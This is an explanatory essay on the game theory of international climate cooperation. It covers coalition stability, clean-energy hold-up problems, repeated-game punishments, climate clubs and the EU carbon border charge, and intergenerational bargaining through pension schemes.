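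Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, model a process in which, at each step, a country joins or leaves the coalition if it would gain by doing so, until no country would gain by moving. The coalition then divides its payoff according to how much each country's arrivals and departures changed the total, averaged over the possible sequences of moves. In an example where pollution harms some countries more than others, charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable coalition.

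In the ten-country game, a charge of 1.5 for leaving would be enough to keep a coalition of four together, and a charge of 31.5 would keep all ten. But such a charge gives countries outside the coalition no reason to join, and a government that foresaw a large charge might be more reluctant to sign.

Countries could also form several small coalitions. Most models allow only one, although Harstad points out that nothing in the theory requires this. In the ten-country game, three separate coalitions of three countries would all be stable. Together they would increase the world's payoff by 144, which is three times as much as one coalition would but only 36% of the gain from full cooperation.

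### Other cost curves

Karp and Simon proved that the limit of three members holds whenever each country's benefit is proportional to total abatement and the marginal cost of abatement rises at a steady or increasing rate. If it rises at an increasing rate throughout, the limit is two. But they see no good reason to assume that real costs behave this way. If marginal cost rises more slowly beyond some point, a newcomer can prompt the members to abate much more, and a coalition of any size can be stable.

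They illustrate this with countries that can replace coal with gas or solar power. Suppose every country gains 1 when any country eliminates its emissions. Gas eliminates half of a country's emissions at a cost of 0.9, and solar eliminates all of them at a cost of 2.95. A coalition of four would choose gas, because each member's switch from gas to solar would cost that member another 2.05 and bring the four a combined gain of only 2. With five members, solar is worthwhile, and each member gains 2.05 after costs. If one left, the other four would go back to gas and the leaver would gain only 2, so no member leaves.

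This coalition is fragile. If solar cost 3.05, each of the five members would gain 1.95 and one would leave. If it cost 2.85, four members would choose solar even without the fifth, so the fifth would leave and benefit without paying. Karp and Simon acknowledge that the stability of large coalitions can depend sensitively on such numbers. The change in costs needed to sustain a large coalition can also be extreme. In the ten-country game, all ten would join if the marginal cost of abatement rose 64 times more slowly once each country abated more than it would in a coalition of nine.

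Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, show how the size of a stable treaty varies under a smoother cost curve. Three countries join if the cost rises with the square of abatement, and two if it rises faster. As the cost gets closer to proportional to abatement, membership grows until it includes every country. The possible gain from cooperation doesn't steadily shrink as membership grows, so they reject the general claim that countries cooperate least when cooperation is most valuable. Barrett's inverse relationship therefore depends on particular cost and benefit functions, and economists have not shown that it must hold for the climate.

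Even a large coalition may reduce emissions only slightly. Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, added trade in fuel and consumer goods and let the coalition set its emissions limits before the outsiders chose theirs. Stable coalitions could then be much larger, but in the paper's numerical examples, world emissions were only slightly lower than without a treaty, however many countries joined.

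### Unequal countries and payments

Identical countries cannot enlarge the coalition by paying one another to stay. In the ten-country game, a coalition of four gains 18 in total, but each member could get 6 by leaving. Keeping all four would take 24, which is more than the coalition has to share.

Payments can bring every country into a treaty when countries differ. Suppose emissions harm only two of the ten countries, and the other eight can cut emissions at the same cost but gain nothing from doing so. The two can together pay each of the eight 2 to abate 2 units, which just covers the cost. Each of the two then gains 8.5 after paying half the total. If one of them left, the other would buy only 1 unit from each of the eight, and the country that left would gain only 8, so both stay. The eight have no temptation to free ride because they don't benefit from anyone else's cuts.

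The scheme fails if emissions harm three countries and leave seven unharmed. Each of the three would gain 12.5 by staying in the scheme but 16 by quitting and letting the other two pay. Paying for other countries' abatement is itself a public good, so countries have a reason to free ride on it. Barrett made the same point about rich countries that compensate poorer ones for protecting biodiversity.

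Other models have given mixed results. According to Harstad's review, differences between countries often reduce the size of the coalition. Barrett found in 2001 that large coalitions of very unequal countries may be impossible without transfers. But Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider found in 1997 that transfers can increase emissions, because a country that expects to be paid for joining later has less reason to commit now. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions were stable without transfers only if they included countries that benefit greatly from emitting and suffer little damage. Those countries add little to the coalition's abatement.

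### Why countries hold back green investment

Countries choose how much clean-energy capacity to build as well as how much fuel to burn. Without a treaty they build too little, even though a country that builds a wind farm gets all the electricity. Harstad argues that this happens because other countries respond by emitting more. In his model, each extra ton of emissions does more damage than the last. When one country replaces fuel with wind power, an extra ton does less harm, so the others burn a little more.

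Suppose there are ten countries, and the damage from an extra ton rises as fast as the benefit from an extra unit of energy falls. If one country builds 11 units of clean capacity, it uses 1 more unit of energy and burns 10 units less fuel. Each of the other nine burns 1 unit more, so world emissions fall by only 1. Each country foresees this and builds less than it would if the others' emissions were fixed. Over longer periods, countries even have a reason to pollute more now, because the others will respond to a dirtier atmosphere by emitting less and building more clean capacity later.

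A treaty can make matters worse by discouraging countries from investing in clean energy before they negotiate. A country that already has plenty of wind power can meet a strict emissions limit cheaply, so the others can insist that it accept one. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because countries that have not invested can take part of the benefit of another country's investment. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

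Countries that expect such bargaining invest less in clean energy beforehand. They also expect the treaty to reduce climate damage, which makes their own investment seem less necessary. They can therefore invest less than they would without a treaty. If clean technology is expensive and long-lasting, a series of short treaties can leave every country worse off than no treaty.

Setting limits far in advance reduces the hold-up problem. A country that knows its limit for the next twenty years can use all the clean energy it builds without accepting a stricter limit in return, and the tighter the limit, the more it will build. But nobody knows what the right limits will be several decades from now. The best treaty length is therefore shorter when the future is very uncertain and longer when the hold-up problem is severe. The first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty,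 lasted five years and the second lasted eight. Countries update their pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement every five years.

### How a short treaty can keep members in

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) found that the hold-up problem can also help keep a coalition together. In its model, members agree on emissions and on how long the treaty will last, but each decides for itself how much to invest in clean energy. Suppose ten countries are expected to join and one stays away. The other nine can sign a long treaty without it, or a short one in the hope that it will join next time. If they sign the short one, they invest little because the next negotiation is near. The absent country then faces higher emissions in the next period, which makes staying away less attractive.

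The coalition's maximum size depends on the discount factor *δ* and on *χ*, the cost of expanding clean energy relative to the cost of doing without energy.

- The remaining members must prefer the short treaty, which they do if the full coalition has at most 1 + 1/(1 − √((*χ* + *δ*)/(*χ* + 1))) members. In a very large coalition, one more member is not worth the lost investment.
- The lost investment must hurt the absent country enough to outweigh what it saves by free riding. If *χ* is greater than *δ*, this limits the coalition to 3 + 2*δ*/(*χ* − *δ*) members. Otherwise this condition sets no limit.

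When *δ* is 0.8, the largest stable coalition has 15 countries if *χ* is 0.5, 11 if it is 1, and only 4 if it is 2. Smaller coalitions are also stable, so the size of the coalition that forms depends partly on what countries expect.

If the treaty also specified investment, the members could keep investing under a short treaty, and the limit would fall back to three. Harstad concludes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that closely monitoring and controlling green investment could do more harm than good. He also recommends that countries settle a treaty's length only after they know who has joined, because announcing it in advance would remove the threat.

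The threat is also weak if countries can build clean energy quickly. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Kollenbach added a second technology that starts working before the next round of negotiations, so members have no reason to hold back investment in it, even under a short treaty. If it is cheap enough, a short treaty does little harm to the absent country, and coalitions shrink to two or three countries. Eichner and Kollenbach cite estimates that solar and onshore wind projects take less than two years to build, compared with five to ten for a large hydroelectric plant and four to thirteen for an offshore wind farm. Since solar and onshore wind are now usually the cheapest new sources of electricity, Battaglini and Harstad's route to a large coalition looks less promising than when they proposed it.

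Karp and Sakamoto found another route to a large treaty that doesn't require a hold-up problem or long commitments. In their model, any member can end the treaty at the start of each period, and a new round of negotiations then produces a small or a large coalition at random. Members of a small coalition end it at the first opportunity because the next round may be better for them. A large coalition lasts if its members are patient and think another large one would be hard to get.

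Success therefore requires what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism". If countries thought a large coalition was very unlikely, they would settle for a mediocre one. If they thought it was almost certain, members of a large coalition would break it up, each hoping to be an outsider next time. Karp and Sakamoto assume that breaking up a treaty doesn't affect the chances of forming a large coalition in the next round, but real governments might find it harder to negotiate with a country that had just abandoned the last agreement.

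## Can retaliation and trade penalties sustain cooperation?

In most of the treaty models above, a country that leaves loses only because the remaining members abate less. Governments can make stronger threats. They deal with one another year after year, so they can refuse to cooperate again with a country that breaks its promise. They can also punish it outside climate policy, for example by taxing its exports.

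### Threats in a repeated game

Suppose the ten countries in the original example play the same game every period. Each cut costs the country making it 5 and gives every country 1, so each country gets 5 per period if all ten cut. They agree to keep cutting as long as everyone does, and to stop for good if anyone cheats, which is called a grim trigger strategy. A country that cheats gets 9 in that period and nothing afterwards. A country that keeps cutting gets 5 in every period, which is worth 5/(1 − *δ*) in total, where *δ* is the discount factor. This is at least as good as cheating if *δ* is at least 4/9.

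Governments could probably meet this condition. If the payoffs are yearly and the discount rate is 3%, a country gains from cheating only if it goes unpunished for more than 27 years. At 20%, which might describe a government thinking mainly of the next election, the limit falls to about four years. These figures assume that each emissions cut brings its benefits at once. Warming follows emissions with a delay, so a cheater would feel the punishment later and the threat would be weaker. The threat also works only if the game has no known last period. If every country knew when the game would end, none would cut emissions in the final period, so none would have anything to lose by cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start.

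Less patient countries can still sustain smaller cuts. In the earlier game where each unit of abatement costs more than the last, ten countries would ideally abate 9 units each, and they can sustain this if *δ* is at least 0.5. If *δ* is only 0.25, they can sustain 4.5 units each, which gives them three quarters of the possible gain.

Harstad adds that clean energy affects both the temptation to cheat and the ability to punish. A country with plenty of wind power gains little by exceeding its emissions limit, so a treaty may be easier to enforce if it requires members to build more wind farms than would otherwise be ideal. But such a country also gains little by burning more fuel to punish someone else. If the main difficulty is getting members to invest, the best enforceable treaty may have to limit investment.

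Patient players can sustain many other outcomes too, including one in which nobody ever cuts emissions. Barrett sees this as a defect of the theory. The repeated game can explain how countries cooperate, which the game played once cannot, but it cannot explain why they ever fail to.

### Why the punishers might forgive

Once the others have stopped cutting emissions, no country would gain by cutting alone, so each has a reason to go along with the grim punishment. But all ten lose 5 per period while the punishment lasts, and they could end it at any time by agreeing to start cutting again. A country that expects the others to agree to this has little to fear from cheating.

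An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the countries that have to carry out a punishment would not all rather call it off. Barrett looked for the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation under this condition. He used a strategy called getting even, in which a country cuts unless it has cheated less often than some other country. If one country cheats once, the others stop cutting for one period while the cheater cuts alone, and then all of them resume. The cheater gets 9 and then −4, a total of 5 instead of the 10 it would have had by keeping its promise. (Tit-for-tat, the better-known strategy of copying the other player's last move, works less well here, because a single lapse sets off an endless series of alternating lapses.)

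During the punishment, each of the other countries receives only *b*, its benefit from the cheater's lone cut. If they forgave the cheater and all *N* countries cut, each would receive *dN* − *c*. They are willing to punish only if *b* is at least *dN* − *c*, so *N* can be at most (*b* + *c*)/*d*. In the example, *b* and *d* are 1 and *c* is 5, so the limit is six countries. With ten, each would get 1 by punishing and 5 by forgiving, so the threat is not credible. Barrett proved that no other strategy does better under his assumptions. If a cut cost 9, all ten countries could sustain full cooperation, but each would gain only 1 from it instead of 5.

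The limit is also six in the version of this game where countries choose whether to join a treaty and members always keep their word. Barrett explains that the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter them from cheating. This bears on a dispute about why states comply with treaties. Chayes and Chayes argued that states generally comply without sanctions, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that they comply because most treaties ask for little. On Barrett's account, both could be right, since few governments might sign a demanding treaty even if all of them kept their word.

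In 2011, Jobst Heitzig, Kai Lessmann and Yong Zou proposed a milder punishment that does not reduce the world's total abatement. A country that falls short must make up the shortfall in the next period, and the others may cut correspondingly less. Suppose countries can make fractions of a cut. If one of the ten skips its cut, it owes two in the next period, and the other nine owe 8/9 of a cut each. The table compares this with the other responses.

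| Response in the period after one country cheats | Payoff to the cheater | Payoff to each other country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgiveness: all ten cut | 5 | 5 |
| Grim trigger: nobody cuts | 0 | 0 |
| Getting even: only the cheater cuts | −4 | 1 |
| Making up: the cheater makes two cuts, the others 8/9 each | 0 | 5.6 |

Under the last rule, the nine do better by punishing the cheater than by forgiving it, and this would be true with any number of countries. The difficulty is that the cheater has to accept the extra cuts. If it kept refusing, its debt would grow and the others' cuts would shrink to zero by the tenth period. A country that can barely meet its target also cannot double it. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* (Chen and Zeckhauser, 2016) objects that solutions based on repeated play take too little account of the differences between large and small countries.

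### Making outsiders pay through trade

Punishing a free rider by emitting more harms everyone, including countries that did nothing wrong, while a trade penalty can target the free rider. In the ten-country game, a country saves 4 by not cutting, whatever the others do, so any penalty above 4 makes cutting the better choice.

However, someone has to impose the penalty. Suppose each member of a treaty imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider. A country that expects five others to join would face a penalty of 5 for staying out, so it joins, but one that expects only three others stays out. This is a coordination game, so the founding members matter a great deal. Barrett notes that the ozone treaty restricts trade with countries outside it, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had no such deterrent.

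In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a club of countries adopt a minimum domestic carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on imports from all other countries. The tariff would apply to all goods, regardless of the emissions from making them, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive. In his model, which tested tariffs of up to 10%, coalitions without penalties are stable only if they cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties can sustain a large coalition that cuts them a lot.

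Fewer regions join when the carbon price is higher. In early results that Nordhaus presented at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, most regions of the world would join at a carbon price of $25 or $50 a ton, but at $75 to $100 the highest participation was only about half that (IIASA 2014). This is because the cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price. If the cost of cutting each extra ton rises by a steady amount, doubling the price quadruples what a member spends on abatement, while the tariff it avoids by joining stays the same.

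Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, calculated the most such a club could achieve. Their model covers 18 industries in 13 countries, the EU and five groups of neighboring countries. A few core members form the club, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and charge outsiders whatever tariffs benefit the members most. A large buyer can gain from a tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. Tariffs are therefore a more believable threat than emitting more, since imposing them need not hurt the members.

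Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Core members | Highest carbon price with everyone in | Cut in world emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU and United States | $53 a ton | 18.3% |
| EU, United States and China | $90 a ton | 28.2% |

The larger core achieves 69% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would, and no country pays the tariffs because every country joins. This result depends on three rival powers agreeing first, which the model assumes. That ideal price is $156 a ton. If the damage from a ton is close to Bilal and Känzig's estimate of more than $1,200, a club charging $90 would still leave most of the worthwhile emissions cuts unmade.

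### Retaliation, small countries and trade law

Outsiders may answer a tariff with tariffs of their own. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow for this and still find that every country joins, because a country facing the combined market of the EU, the United States and China would suffer more harm than it could inflict. But outsiders in their model can retaliate only through trade taxes, while a real government could also restrict exports of vital materials or withdraw cooperation on security.

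Chen and Zeckhauser think a uniform carbon price would require too much of small countries, which have little reason to cut emissions without an agreement. In their numerical example, one country is four times as large as the other but contributes about sixteen times as much. If an agreement made both contribute in proportion to their size, the small country's payoff would fall from 0.35 to 0.07, and it would refuse. A tariff might force the small country to join, but it would be worse off than if nobody had proposed a club.

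Chen and Zeckhauser recommend that countries bargain upward from what each would do alone. In their example, both countries then contribute more than before and both gain, though the large one still contributes almost eight times as much as the small one. Other remedies have drawbacks. A lower carbon price for small countries would leave some cheap cuts unmade, and they doubt that voters in large countries would accept sending carbon revenue abroad. Their own plan gives every country a reason to sign, but they too rely on reputation or the fear of sanctions to stop countries from cheating later.

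Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings and, with some exceptions, not to discriminate among one another. A uniform tariff on all countries outside a climate club would conflict with both promises. A charge based on the carbon emitted in making a product is easier to defend, particularly if domestic producers pay the same carbon price.

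### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union's border charge on carbon, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), is the closest existing policy to a club tariff. Large industrial plants in the EU need a permit for each ton they emit. The EU has given many of them free permits so that they can compete with foreign rivals that pay less for carbon or nothing. It is phasing out free permits between 2026 and 2034, according to ODI's *CBAM Briefing Paper*, and using the border charge to protect these companies instead. Importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen must buy certificates for the emissions from making those goods. They can deduct any carbon price paid in the country of origin.

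This deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. Suppose making a ton of steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 a ton. If the exporting country has no carbon price, the importer owes the EU €160. If it also charges €80, the importer owes nothing, the steel costs the same in Europe, and the exporting country's government collects the €160. A carbon price at home therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of goods sold to the EU. It still raises the cost of goods sold elsewhere, so a country that exports little to Europe has little reason to adopt one.

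The EU's carbon border charge has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026), but no payments had fallen due by March. Investors reacted long before then. When the EU announced its agreement on the charge, the share prices of affected firms fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points relative to others, according to the German central bank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (Bundesbank, 2026).

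More countries are adopting the EU's carbon border charge, and the range of goods it covers is growing. Iceland and Norway will apply it from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from January 2028, so that manufacturers can't avoid the charge on steel by importing finished parts. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists the criteria for choosing them. Carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's cost, imports must make up at least 10% of its EU market, and its production must emit at least 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. The yearly value of the imports covered would rise from €111 billion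 to €265 billion. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The Parliament and the member governments still have to adopt it formally.

Much depends on which foreign policies count as a carbon price. In November 2026 the European Commission issued rules for the deduction that explicitly include Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, 2026). India's scheme awards credits to companies that cut their emissions below a set level, and Shukla and Shandilya argue in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* (2026) that this may not meet the EU's test. Britain, which will introduce its own border charge in 2027, has recognized the Indian scheme, but Open Magazine's *UK CBAM EXPLAINED* (2026) cautions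 that recognition does not guarantee exporters an exemption.

### Has the charge spread carbon pricing?

*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compared 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. Countries that relied more on selling goods covered by the charge to the EU became more likely to announce carbon pricing after the European Commission previewed it in 2019. Each additional percentage point of this exposure raised the probability of adopting carbon pricing by about 2%. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

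This is some evidence that the charge works as an incentive, but countries that trade heavily with the EU often have other reasons to copy its policies. Chen and Zeckhauser cite a 2012 study by McLean and Stone, published years before the border charge, which found that most countries that ratified the Kyoto Protocol or restricted their carbon emissions belonged to the EU or hoped for closer ties with it. We also can't tell from an announcement how high the carbon price will be.

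Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz simulated an EU carbon price of $100 a ton using trade data for 43 countries and 56 sectors. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research summarizes the results in *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026). Without a border charge, EU emissions fall by 505 million tons a year, but world emissions fall by only 305 million, because some production moves abroad and lower European demand makes fossil fuels cheaper elsewhere. With the charge, world emissions fall by 399 million tons. If other governments can respond, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopt carbon prices to avoid paying it, and the reduction reaches 691 million tons.

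That is still less than 2% of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. China would join only at a carbon price below $20. Extending the charge to more sectors could bring in more countries, including the United States.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more pessimistic about border charges, because in their calculation no government adopts a carbon price to avoid one. If every country set the border taxes that suited it best, world emissions would fall by only 1.2%. The effect is small partly because most emissions come from industries that trade little. Border taxes also lower the price of fuel, so countries without a carbon tax burn more of it. And if a tax is based on the average emissions of a country's whole industry, a single firm can't lower its tax by cutting its own emissions. The EU partly avoids this problem by accepting verified emissions figures from individual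 plants.

### The case made by developing countries

India, South Africa and other developing countries object that the EU imposed its carbon price on them without their agreement. According to Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), many think it is unfair and limits their options for industrial development. Other EU rules, on deforestation and companies' supply chains, also make it more expensive for them to sell to Europe. Developing countries raised the complaint again at the 2026 climate summit, as Chatterjee and Kung described in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network.

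Part of the burden is administrative. Das (2026) reports in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that small Indian steel exporters face new costs for reporting their emissions as well as weaker European demand. A government that lacks the staff to run a carbon market cannot collect the revenue itself, so the money goes to the EU. Fuchs and Reverdy report in *The EU is exporting carbon pricing through trade* that lower-income countries have barely responded to the charge, and recommend giving those countries technical help. Developing countries with cheap renewable electricity could benefit, because their manufacturers could make low-carbon steel or fertiliser and gain an advantage over dirtier competitors in the EU market. That takes investment, though, and affordable capital is scarce in many of these countries.

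### How the charge differs from a club

Fuchs and Reverdy call the EU's border charge a unilateral version of a climate club. Under Nordhaus's tariff, a company selling shirts or making steel with clean electricity would pay if its country stayed outside the club. The EU's charge costs the clean steelmaker little and the shirt company nothing, so it is easier to justify as equal treatment but puts much less pressure on governments. A country can also keep paying it indefinitely. And the EU sets the terms alone, whereas the members of a club would negotiate a common carbon price.

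Brazil, China and the EU have begun to cooperate on carbon pricing through the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, a voluntary group they launched at the 2025 climate summit. It had 13 members and 34 observers by November 2026, when Indonesia and South Korea joined, according to *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. WRI (2026), an American research organization that attends as an observer, wants more developing countries to take part.

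The group includes two of the three economies in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's larger core, but its published plans cover market design, emissions accounting and offsets. They don't include a common carbon price or a tariff on outsiders, and in Nordhaus's model a coalition without penalties achieves very little. Shared accounting rules could still help settle disputes like the one over India's credits by making it easier to compare what companies in different countries pay for their emissions.

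## Why can future generations not strike a bargain with the present one?

Retaliation and trade penalties can work between countries because countries exist at the same time and expect to deal with one another again. But as the philosopher Douglas MacLean (2015) notes in *Prisoner's Dilemmas, intergenerational asymmetry, and climate change ethics*, people who do not exist yet cannot bargain with the present generation, return its favours, compensate it or punish it.

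### The pure intergenerational problem

In 2003 Gardiner described an extreme case he called the pure intergenerational problem. In it, generations do not overlap, and each one's pollution harms only later ones. Gardiner claims that nearly every generation would rather that all generations restrained themselves than that all overpolluted, but that each generation, when its turn comes to decide, does better by overpolluting, whatever the others do.

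Suppose restraint costs a generation 2 and gives the next one 5. The table shows the payoffs for any generation after the first.

| | Previous generation restrained itself | Previous generation did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This generation restrains itself | 3 | −2 |
| This generation does not | 5 | 0 |

If every generation restrains itself, all but the first get 3, and if none does, they all get 0. But a generation can't change what the previous one did, and it gets 2 more by polluting whether or not the previous one polluted. The first generation doesn't benefit from anyone else's restraint. It gets −2 if it restrains itself and 0 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to begin.

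The payoffs in the table have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, and some writers call this an intergenerational prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner thinks that is a mistake, because the structure differs in ways that matter for policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would gain if an outside power made them all cooperate. Here the first generation would lose, because universal restraint takes it from 0 to −2. Any generation already in power is in much the same position. The fifth may have inherited 5 from the fourth, but it keeps that whatever it does, so its only decision is whether to give up 2 to benefit someone else.

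The usual remedies are also unavailable. Generations that never coexist cannot set up a body to punish free riders, something countries find hard but could in principle do. Later generations also cannot deter polluters by threatening to retaliate, because the generation that pollutes is dead before they can respond. Gardiner adds that separate countries could even merge, while separate generations can at best act as if they were one.

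The example is mild because each generation harms only the next. In a later version, which Gardiner calls the tyranny of the contemporary in *We Never Had Paris* (2026), each generation gains modestly from an activity that severely harms every later one. If every generation pollutes, gaining 2 for itself and taking 5 from each later generation, the second generation ends up with −3, the fourth with −13 and the tenth with −43.

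Climate change resembles this version because people benefit from the energy in fossil fuels immediately, while the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Gardiner points out that delay makes the problem harder to solve, because people keep building power plants and factories that burn fossil fuels. Delay can also force terrible choices on later people. A generation that has crossed a dangerous climate threshold might have to emit even more to protect itself, and could claim self-defence for harming a later generation.

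### Whom do governments represent?

These models treat a generation as a single selfish player. In practice, governments make the decisions, and they claim to act for the future as well as the present. Gardiner distinguishes three possibilities. A government might protect all its citizens, including those not yet born, for as long as the country lasts. It might serve only its current citizens, perhaps mainly the older and more powerful ones. Or its leaders might pursue only their own interests over the next few elections. The prisoner's dilemma between countries assumes the first kind of government, but Gardiner thinks governments behave more like the other two. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, he argues that existing institutions crowd out concern for later generations, perhaps without anyone intending it.

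Gardiner uses the term "shadow solution" for an agreement that serves only current citizens or their leaders. Governments that cared mainly about older citizens would cut emissions somewhat, but he expects them to prefer measures that pay off within a lifetime, such as forty-year plans for adapting to a warmer climate, military spending, or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight).

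The conflict between generations is one part of what Gardiner calls a perfect moral storm, several problems that occur together and each tempt people to act badly. Climate change is global, so countries can shift burdens onto one another. It also harms other species, which have no say, and existing theories and institutions deal poorly with the distant future. He argues that together these problems encourage moral corruption, meaning distorted ways of thinking and talking that hide what the present generation is doing. People may exaggerate scientific doubt, praise weak agreements as triumphs, or attend only to considerations that excuse delay.

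Gardiner suspects that the prisoner's dilemma between countries is popular partly because it conveniently draws attention to what other countries are doing and away from what people alive today owe future generations. That is possible, but economists also study countries for the innocent reason that countries sign treaties.

Gardiner's account does make predictions. In his 2011 book, also called *A Perfect Moral Storm*, he sketched how a series of self-interested generations would respond as the danger grew. Between 1990 and 2009 they would do very little, and from 2010 to 2029 they would make modest emissions cuts. From 2030 they would cut more, but put most of their effort into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, he therefore replies to defenders of recent climate policy that he expected some progress. This makes his account hard to test, since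 weak policies and gradually improving ones both fit it. He accepts that substantial progress of the right kind would count against it, but he doesn't say how much would be enough.

### Cooperation when generations overlap

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargains that benefit everyone involved. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, notes that such a theory seems to let people use up resources whenever it suits them, because people in the far future have nothing to offer in return. Gauthier answered that generations overlap and "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person deals with both older and younger people, and the younger ones will deal with people younger still.

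Jacques Crémer showed in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) that people who know when they will leave a group can still cooperate if they leave at different times. Suppose ten people work together for ten years each, and every year the longest-serving member retires and a newcomer arrives. As in the ten-country game, each contribution takes 5 from the contributor and gives 1 to each of the ten.

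If all ten retired on the same day, cooperation would unravel from the last year backwards, as it does between countries that know when their game will end. But if they retire one at a time, they can agree that everyone contributes except the person in their last year, and that if anyone else holds back, all of them stop for good. The prospect of free-riding in their last year then gives each worker a reason to contribute until then. A worker with two years left who contributes now gets 4 this year and 9 the next, a total of 13. Holding back now would bring 8 this year and nothing afterwards. Workers with more years left have even more to lose by holding back.

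Michihiro Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a much more general result. If players are patient, live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. But newcomers must know how earlier players behaved, or they cannot tell whether the rule still holds.

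In Crémer's group, however, contributions help people who are present and can respond. Cutting emissions mostly helps people who come later, so the younger generation needs some way to reward the older one for cutting them.

### How pensions can reward restraint

In *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, Antonio Rangel (2003) proposed a way to reward a generation for investing in later ones. Forward goods, such as education or a stable climate, require one generation to give something up for later ones, while backward goods, such as pensions, require the young to give something up for the old. Rangel found that selfish generations invest too little in forward goods when these stand alone, but can invest the right amount if receiving backward goods depends on it.

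In a simplified model, each generation works and then retires. While working, it can restrain its emissions, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the next generation's by 5. It can also pay a pension to the retired, which lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises theirs by 6. Every generation follows the rule that workers pay a pension only to retirees who, while working, restrained their emissions and paid any pension they owed.

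| Choice of a working generation | Cost while working | Value of its own pension | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrains emissions and pays the pension | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Pays the pension only | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Restrains emissions only | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing both is the best choice even for the first generation, which has not benefited from anyone's restraint, so the arrangement can start. The threat to withhold pensions is also believable, because workers who refuse to pay retirees who broke the rule save 3 and still qualify for their own pensions.

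The arrangement works only if pensions are worth more to the old than they cost the young, for example because retired people have little other income. In the table that surplus is 3, enough to cover the cost of restraint. If restraint cost 4, a generation would do better to refuse everything. People also discount future pensions, so at 3% a year over thirty years, the pension would have to be worth about 12 instead of 6. There must also be no known last generation, because workers who expect nobody to support them have no reason to support anyone else.

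The bargain also depends on people being able to lose their pensions. If a law guaranteed them, a generation could pay its share, keep polluting and end up with 3 instead of 1. Rangel likewise found that making backward goods mandatory reduces voluntary investment in forward goods. Actual pensions usually depend on people's contributions, income or residence, not on what their generation did about emissions. His model therefore shows that selfish generations could cooperate, but it is weak evidence that existing pensions protect the climate. He also found that an ageing population can invest more in the future, which fits the example because a longer retirement makes a pension worth more.

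### Damage that arrives centuries later

Suppose restraint helps only people ten generations away. The table of choices doesn't change, because each generation's reward is its pension. In theory, a chain of selfish people could therefore protect the climate of the year 2300.

But everyone alive would gain by keeping the pensions and dropping the requirement of restraint, since each generation would then get 3 instead of 1. If restraint helps the next generation, that generation has a reason to object because it would lose 5, and it will soon decide who gets a pension. If the benefit is three centuries away, nobody alive loses from the change. Overlap between generations therefore protects most against damage that arrives within the lifetimes of today's young people.

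Much of the damage from climate change will come later than that. Gardiner cites tentative projections by the UN's climate science panel that over 2,000 years the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres if the world warms by 1.5°C, and by 19 to 22 metres if it warms by 5°C. About a billion people now live on land less than 10 metres above the high-tide line.

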